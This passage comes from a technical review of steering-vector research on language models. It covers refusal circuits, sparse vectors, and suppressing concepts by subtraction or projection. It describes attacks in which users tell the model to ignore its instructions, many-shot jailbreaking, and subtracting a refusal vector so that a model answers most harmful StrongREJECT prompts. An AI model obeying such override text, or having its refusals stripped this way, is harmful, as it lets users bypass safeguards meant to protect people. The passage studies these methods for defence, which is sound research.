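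If m is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with the circuit only, the faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 0.85. Cheng and colleagues used 0.85 as their threshold, which DiffMean reached with about 10% of the connections in Gemma and 11% in Llama. Steering through only the remaining connections had almost no effect. The preference vectors needed slightly larger circuits, with 16,500 connections in Llama compared with 13,500 for DiffMean and 12,000 for language modelling.

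The circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, measured as the share of the smaller circuit's connections that were also in the larger one. Two random sets that each contained 10% of all connections would overlap by only about 10%. The circuits were also largely interchangeable, since most of the effect remained when Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector but let it act only through another vector's circuit. Random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.1.

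This is good evidence that the three vectors change refusal by similar means, but some overlap is expected. All three act at the same layer and produce the same kinds of answer, and the connections that help write "I cannot" near the output may be the same whatever caused the refusal. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal. Measuring the overlap with a vector for something unrelated, such as weddings, would show how much of the circuit is specific to refusal.

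### Where the vector acts

An attention head determines which earlier tokens to read from and what information to pass on from them. To freeze the choice of tokens, Cheng and colleagues recorded the unsteered model's attention scores at every layer and used them in the steered model. This reduced the DiffMean vector's performance by an average of only 8.83% across Gemma, Llama and Qwen3-8B. Freezing the information that the heads pass on reduced it by 64%.

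A possible mathematical reason is that when the same vector is added at every token, it contributes nearly the same amount to an attention head's output whichever tokens the head attends to. Because the model rescales each token's activation, the attention scores can slightly change the size of this contribution, but not its direction. The result may therefore not hold for prompt-only steering, which alters only a few positions and works only if later tokens attend to them.

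Cheng and colleagues ran the freezing tests only on DiffMean, but the circuits suggest that the trained vectors act similarly. For each of the three vectors, at most 1% of the most important connections in Gemma and at most 11% in Llama affect which tokens a head attends to.

Cheng and colleagues also used the logit lens, which compares an internal vector with the output vector for each word in the vocabulary, to see which words each head's contribution favours. One head in layer 16 of Gemma favoured words related to "forbidden" with all three vectors. Another, in layer 25, favoured words related to harm with the DiffMean and preference vectors but not with the language-modelling one. These labels give only a rough idea of what the heads do, because they picked the clearest words from each list of the top 20, and the full lists contain many unrelated fragments.

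### Removing most of the vector

Most coordinates of these vectors are unnecessary for controlling refusal. Cheng and colleagues used gradients to rank the coordinates by how strongly increasing each one would promote the steered behaviour, then set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of the coordinates set to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

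The sparsest version of Llama's DiffMean vector kept only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates. Subtracting it suppressed refusal almost as well as subtracting the full vector, producing unsafe answers to 83% of the StrongREJECT prompts instead of 87%. But adding it made the model refuse only about 4% of harmless requests, compared with 97% when the full vector was added.

Sparse vectors are easier to study, but removing 84% of the DiffMean vector's coordinates increased the damage that steering did to Gemma's language modeling. On a broad collection of ordinary text, Gemma's perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector, and 20.1 with the sparse one.

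The coordinates kept for each method overlapped more than chance would predict. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a small shared subspace that matters most for steering. However, they selected the coordinates by gradient, which mainly reflects what later layers respond to at that point in the model, so two very different vectors could keep many of the same coordinates. The overlap is therefore better evidence of which parts of the activation the model uses to decide whether to refuse than of similarity between the original vectors.

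### Why the similarities differ between studies

In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues report high cosine similarities between RePS and language-modelling vectors for the same concept. The logit lens also associates the two kinds of vector with similar words. In the refusal study, however, the similarity between preference and language-modelling vectors was at most 0.42.

The choice of model can't fully explain this, because both studies include Gemma-2-2B. Shared training text can't explain it either, because each study trained both vectors on the same wanted responses. The refusal study used layer 15 and AxBench used layers 10 and 20, but neither study tested whether the layer matters.

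The loss is a more promising explanation for the similar vectors, because RePS is almost language modelling if its weight β⁺ is a sum over tokens. But Cheng and colleagues multiply the difference in log-probability by 0.02 for Gemma and 0.00001 for Llama before using it as a weight. For a difference of 200, the weight would be at most 4 instead of 200, so the rejected response would affect training much more.

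The task probably matters too, because more directions can work when the task requires less of the vector. The model already gives both refusals and compliant answers, and the first few words often determine which one follows. Cheng and colleagues got better results by training on only the first 64 tokens.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They built steering directions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in three ways: averaging the differences, principal component analysis, and singular value decomposition, which is similar but doesn't subtract the mean first. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a single direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, and several distinct directions worked about equally well.

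Refusal in other contexts was much harder to capture. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Even interventions that combined five directions could not reliably control this refusal. The number of directions that work therefore depends on what triggers the refusal, even when the answers look similar. None of these directions came from training on the model's outputs, so the study doesn't test RePS.

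Training settings could also lower the similarity. The preference vectors that Cheng and colleagues selected were trained for only one or two passes through the data, while the language-modelling vectors were trained for eight or nine. Because Adam updates coordinates even when their gradients are small, a trained vector can pick up random movement in coordinates that hardly affect the output. This would reduce cosine similarity without changing how well the vector works. Comparing two runs of the same method with different random seeds would show how much of the gap comes from this noise.

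### What happens when steering is too strong

In one example from Wu and colleagues, RePS and language-modelling vectors fail in different ways at a very high steering factor. A user asks which herbs to dry, and each vector steers the model towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. At a factor of 40, neither answer names a herb. The RePS vector produces strings of phrases such as "a joyous gathering that brings delight", while the language-modelling vector produces mostly repeated words and commas, such as "joyful, delightful, while, is, delightful, delightful is".

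Wu and colleagues report the same pattern across all concepts. They suggest that RePS learns directions that represent whole sequences, while language modelling learns directions closer to individual words. This would fit the language-modelling vectors' better detection scores, since vocabulary alone is enough to detect most AxBench concepts. But the logit-lens results don't clearly support this suggestion, because one might expect a vector tied more closely to words to favour different words from the RePS vector.

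The RePS vector may also have steered the model less strongly, if it was shorter than the language-modelling one. Comparing texts generated with both vectors scaled to the same length would show whether the difference comes from their directions. The judge's fluency scores can't show this, because they followed similar trends for both methods.

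## Suppressing a concept

When an ordinary request calls for a concept, RePS vectors suppress it less well than an instruction in the prompt does. On larger models, they suppress it better than the instruction when a user tells the model to ignore its instructions. Wu and colleagues didn't test DiffMean in either situation, so the evidence on suppression with difference-of-means vectors comes mostly from other behaviours and models.

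### Subtracting a vector and projecting it out

Subtraction is steering with a negative factor, so it moves every activation by the same amount. Projection removes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h → h − [(h·v)/‖v‖²] v

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) gives this formula for a DiffMean direction, applied at every token and every layer.

The four texts from the earlier two-dimensional example illustrate the difference. Their DiffMean vector is v = (3,1), and subtracting it here means adding −1 times v.

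| Text | Activation | After subtraction | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About enzymes | (3,1) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| About enzymes | (5,1) | (2,0) | (0.2,−0.6) |
| Other | (1,1) | (−2,0) | (−0.2,0.6) |
| Other | (1,−1) | (−2,−2) | (0.4,−1.2) |

Subtraction leaves the second enzyme text with a positive component along v and gives both of the other texts a negative one. A larger factor would fix the first problem but worsen the second. Projection sets the component to zero in all four texts and has no factor to choose. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of steering in image models, uses projection for that reason.

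Subtracting too much can promote unwanted content. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how subtracting a concept's contribution to the scores a model gives possible next words lowers the scores of words the concept favours, but raises those of words it disfavours. These unrelated words can then dominate the text. The paper's remedy is to subtract only positive contributions. Similarly, the null intervention in RePS training leaves activations with a negative component unchanged.

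Projection can also remove too much, because ordinary texts don't necessarily average zero along v. Suppose they average 5 and enzyme texts average 8. Projection moves both to 0, whereas moving them to 5 would remove the concept and leave the average ordinary text unchanged. ACE, one of the methods Siu and colleagues tested on refusal, uses this kind of reference point. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that plain projection sometimes does too little and sometimes makes the output collapse. Its fix is to remove whatever the two classes have in common from the direction before projecting.

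RePS trains its steering vectors with projection but suppresses concepts by subtraction at test time, so it never trains the vectors with a negative factor. Wu and colleagues report no scores for projection at test time, so the effect of this mismatch is unknown.

### Scores on ordinary requests

For the suppression test, Wu and colleagues replace the concept rating c with 2 − c, then take its harmonic mean with the instruction and fluency ratings as before. The competing prompt is an instruction to leave the concept out, even if the answer then seems out of context. GPT-4o-mini writes this instruction, which goes before the user's request.

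| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Language modelling | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting scores highest in every case, and RePS reaches 58 to 86% of prompting's score. RePS scores about the same as language modelling or slightly lower on Gemma-2, but 0.123 and 0.091 higher on Gemma-3.

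The pattern was reversed for inserting concepts, with RePS having a clear advantage at some Gemma-2 layers and a very small one on Gemma-3. How well a method inserts concepts therefore doesn't predict how well it suppresses them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also cites earlier work in which models were often easier to steer in one direction than the other.

The Gemma-2 scores cast doubt on whether the negative half of the RePS loss, which trains vectors to remove a concept, helps with suppression. Language-modelling vectors have no such training, yet they suppress concepts at least as well on Gemma-2. Wu and colleagues take the Gemma-3 scores as a sign that RePS scales better, but the Gemma-3 tests also used different training instructions, longer answers and fewer concepts, so model size is one of several possible explanations. They chose the training settings by how well vectors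 inserted concepts, so they didn't tune either objective for suppression.

The table also has no row for a model without a defence. If an unsteered model left out the concept in half its answers, and those answers were otherwise perfect, it would score 1.0, almost as high as RePS on Gemma-3. The scores can therefore rank the three methods but don't show how much suppression the vectors add.

### Users who tell the model to ignore its instructions

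Wu and colleagues then tested 20 rules about the form of an answer, such as using emojis, writing only in Spanish or including an email address. They trained vectors to make the model follow each rule and subtracted them to make it stop. A program checked whether each answer followed the rule, while language models still rated relevance and fluency.

In the attack, the user asks for the forbidden format and tries to override any instruction against it. In one example, the user requests the names of actors with their start dates in a fixed format, and tells the model that it is unsafe and should ignore all the following instructions not to use the format. Wu and colleagues chose the steering factors using requests without such attacks, so they didn't tune the vectors to resist the attacks.

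Each cell below gives the score without the attack, then the score with it. Prompting doesn't depend on the layer, so its Gemma-2 scores appear twice.

| Defence | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the request | 0.843 → 0.774 | 0.843 → 0.774 | 0.924 → 0.561 | 0.924 → 0.561 | 0.769 → 0.427 | 0.774 → 0.275 |
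| Language modelling | 1.083 → 0.750 | 1.005 → 0.428 | 1.198 → 0.873 | 1.030 → 0.542 | 1.041 → 0.728 | 0.969 → 0.700 |
| RePS | 1.039 → 0.808 | 0.983 → 0.557 | 1.124 → 0.952 | 0.960 → 0.518 | 1.104 → 0.870 | 0.960 → 0.734 |

Under attack, RePS scores about twice as high as the instruction on Gemma-3-12B and more than twice as high on the 27B model. Wu and colleagues explain that larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

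*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* concludes that vectors are more robust than prompts on all four models. In the two Gemma-2 models, this holds for RePS only at the earlier of the two layers tested. At the later layer, the prompt scores higher than RePS under attack (0.774 against 0.557 in one model, and 0.561 against 0.518 in the other).

The vectors already beat this instruction on ordinary requests, so part of their lead under attack isn't due to the attack. Comparing the percentage of its score that each method loses separates the attack's effect from that earlier lead. On the 12B and 27B models, the instruction loses 44% and 64% of its score under attack, while RePS loses only 21% and 24%. On the 2B model, the instruction loses less than RePS, 8% compared with 22% and 43%.

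This test supports RePS over language modelling more strongly than the ordinary requests do. Language modelling scores higher in five of the six columns without the attack, but under attack RePS scores higher in five and loses a smaller share of its score in all six. However, the averages cover only 20 rules and one training run per vector.

Putting the instruction after the user's request sharply lowered its score on Gemma-3, from 0.815 to 0.171 on the 12B model and from 0.815 to 0.135 on the 27B model. This is probably because the attack includes a command to ignore instructions that come later.

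### Rules that are hard to suppress

On Gemma-3-12B, subtracting the steering vector worked well against answers in a particular language, emojis and exclamation marks, but badly against double line breaks between paragraphs, the passive voice and the past tense. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first three differ more from the model's usual writing, so the training examples give the vector a stronger signal.

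The checking programs may matter as much. They count one passive verb as fully following the passive-voice rule, and one double line break as fully following the paragraph rule. Almost any answer of several paragraphs would therefore fail both suppression checks, even if steering had made passive verbs and double line breaks much rarer. But any answer in English passes the check for suppressing Spanish.

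Suppression can also remove a format but leave a mention of it. In one published example, the user asks for instructions on wrapping a present, written only in capital letters. With the vector subtracted, the answer's first line still includes the phrase "using all capital letters", but the steps that follow are in mixed case.

### Long prompts full of bad examples

Many-shot jailbreaking is a longer attack that precedes the real request with up to 200 questions and answers that break the instruction. Wu and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-12B, subtracting the RePS vector only at the last 100 prompt tokens and the generated tokens. As the number of examples grew, subtracting the vector worked much better than an instruction at the start of the prompt and about as well as one at the end.

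However, an instruction at the end of the prompt can leak into the answer. In one example, the 27B model begins its answer by explaining that it will avoid all capitals, which reveals the hidden instruction to the user. A steering vector can't leak this way because it contains no text for the model to repeat.

The instruction at the end did surprisingly well here, given that the published examples of both attacks tell the model to ignore whatever follows. The ranking of defences evidently depends on details of the attack, and two attacks are too few to show which defence is generally safer.

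Bao and colleagues studied the reverse situation, where the user's request forbids a concept that the method should insert. They found that steering prompts were less robust than vectors, which supports the view that vectors resist contrary instructions but doesn't test suppression.

### Removing averaged directions

Wu and colleagues' suppression tables don't include DiffMean. The closest comparison is Cheng and colleagues' study of refusal, where subtracting a DiffMean vector worked about as well as subtracting one trained with the positive half of the RePS loss. Other studies remove averaged directions without comparing them with trained ones, and their success varies greatly with the behaviour.

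Refusal is the easiest case, since projecting out one direction can remove most of it. Capitulation, where a model gives way to pressure from the user, is much harder to suppress. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applied the same method to eight models from two families. Projection at all layers removed only about a quarter of the behaviour, and models below 7 billion parameters had no usable direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) had already reported the lack of a usable direction in two small models.

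In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), projecting out an averaged direction removed most of an unwanted behaviour, leaving 9 and 5 cases in two separate tests. As a control, projecting out a random direction changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers but left the behaviour in place. The averaged direction's effect therefore did not come only from disturbing the model.

A vector can also suppress a behaviour without pointing along that behaviour's averaged direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with persona vectors that were not extracted to control sycophancy. Vectors for doubting and scrutinising personas achieved 68 to 98% of CAA's reduction in sycophancy, though they were largely independent of the sycophancy direction. Low similarity between a RePS vector and a DiffMean vector would therefore be little help in predicting which suppresses better.

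Subtracting a direction sometimes promotes the concept it was meant to suppress. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well, yet suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. DiffMean has no step that would reveal such a reversal before someone tests the vector. RePS training would reveal it for addition, because the loss would rise if adding the vector made the steered response less likely. RePS training doesn't test subtraction, so its advantage for suppression is possible but hasn't been demonstrated.

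### What linear erasure guarantees

Projecting out the DiffMean direction has a mathematical advantage over projecting out a RePS vector because it guarantees that examples with and without the concept have the same average activation, at least on the data used to compute the direction. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, uses a criterion called linear guardedness, which activations meet if no linear predictor can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess would. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that, for a concept that is either present or absent, activations meet this criterion if and only if the two averages are equal.

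In the four-text example, the averages start at (4,1) and (1,0). Projecting out their difference, (3,1), moves both to (0.1,−0.3), which meets the criterion. Subtracting a vector moves both averages by the same amount, so the gap between them remains (3,1) and a linear predictor works as well as before. Projecting out a different vector generally leaves a gap too. If RePS found the pure enzyme direction (1,0), the remaining gap would be (0,1).

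That gap is only a difference in style, and a user who wants to suppress the concept of enzymes has no reason to remove it. The guarantee covers every average difference between the two sets of texts, whether or not it is part of the concept.

It also covers only linear predictors. After the projection, all four activations are multiples of (1,−3), with multipliers of 0 and 0.2 for the enzyme texts and −0.2 and 0.4 for the others. No single threshold separates the two classes, but accepting only multipliers between −0.1 and 0.3 picks out exactly the enzyme texts. The layers after an intervention are nonlinear, so they could in principle recover the concept in the same way.

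*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) warns that even a log-linear downstream classifier may leak information about an erased concept. SwordBench notes that a single projection often fails to remove a concept, and that repeating the projection until a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept can substantially damage unrelated features.

The erasure results measure what a predictor can read from the activations, while Wu and colleagues' suppression scores measure what the model writes. Subtracting a vector, for example, can change the output even though a linear predictor can still read the concept just as well. So neither DiffMean's erasure guarantee nor RePS's suppression scores show which method suppresses a concept better. To settle that, a test would have to both subtract and project out each vector at the same layer, on the same requests, with and without an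 attack.
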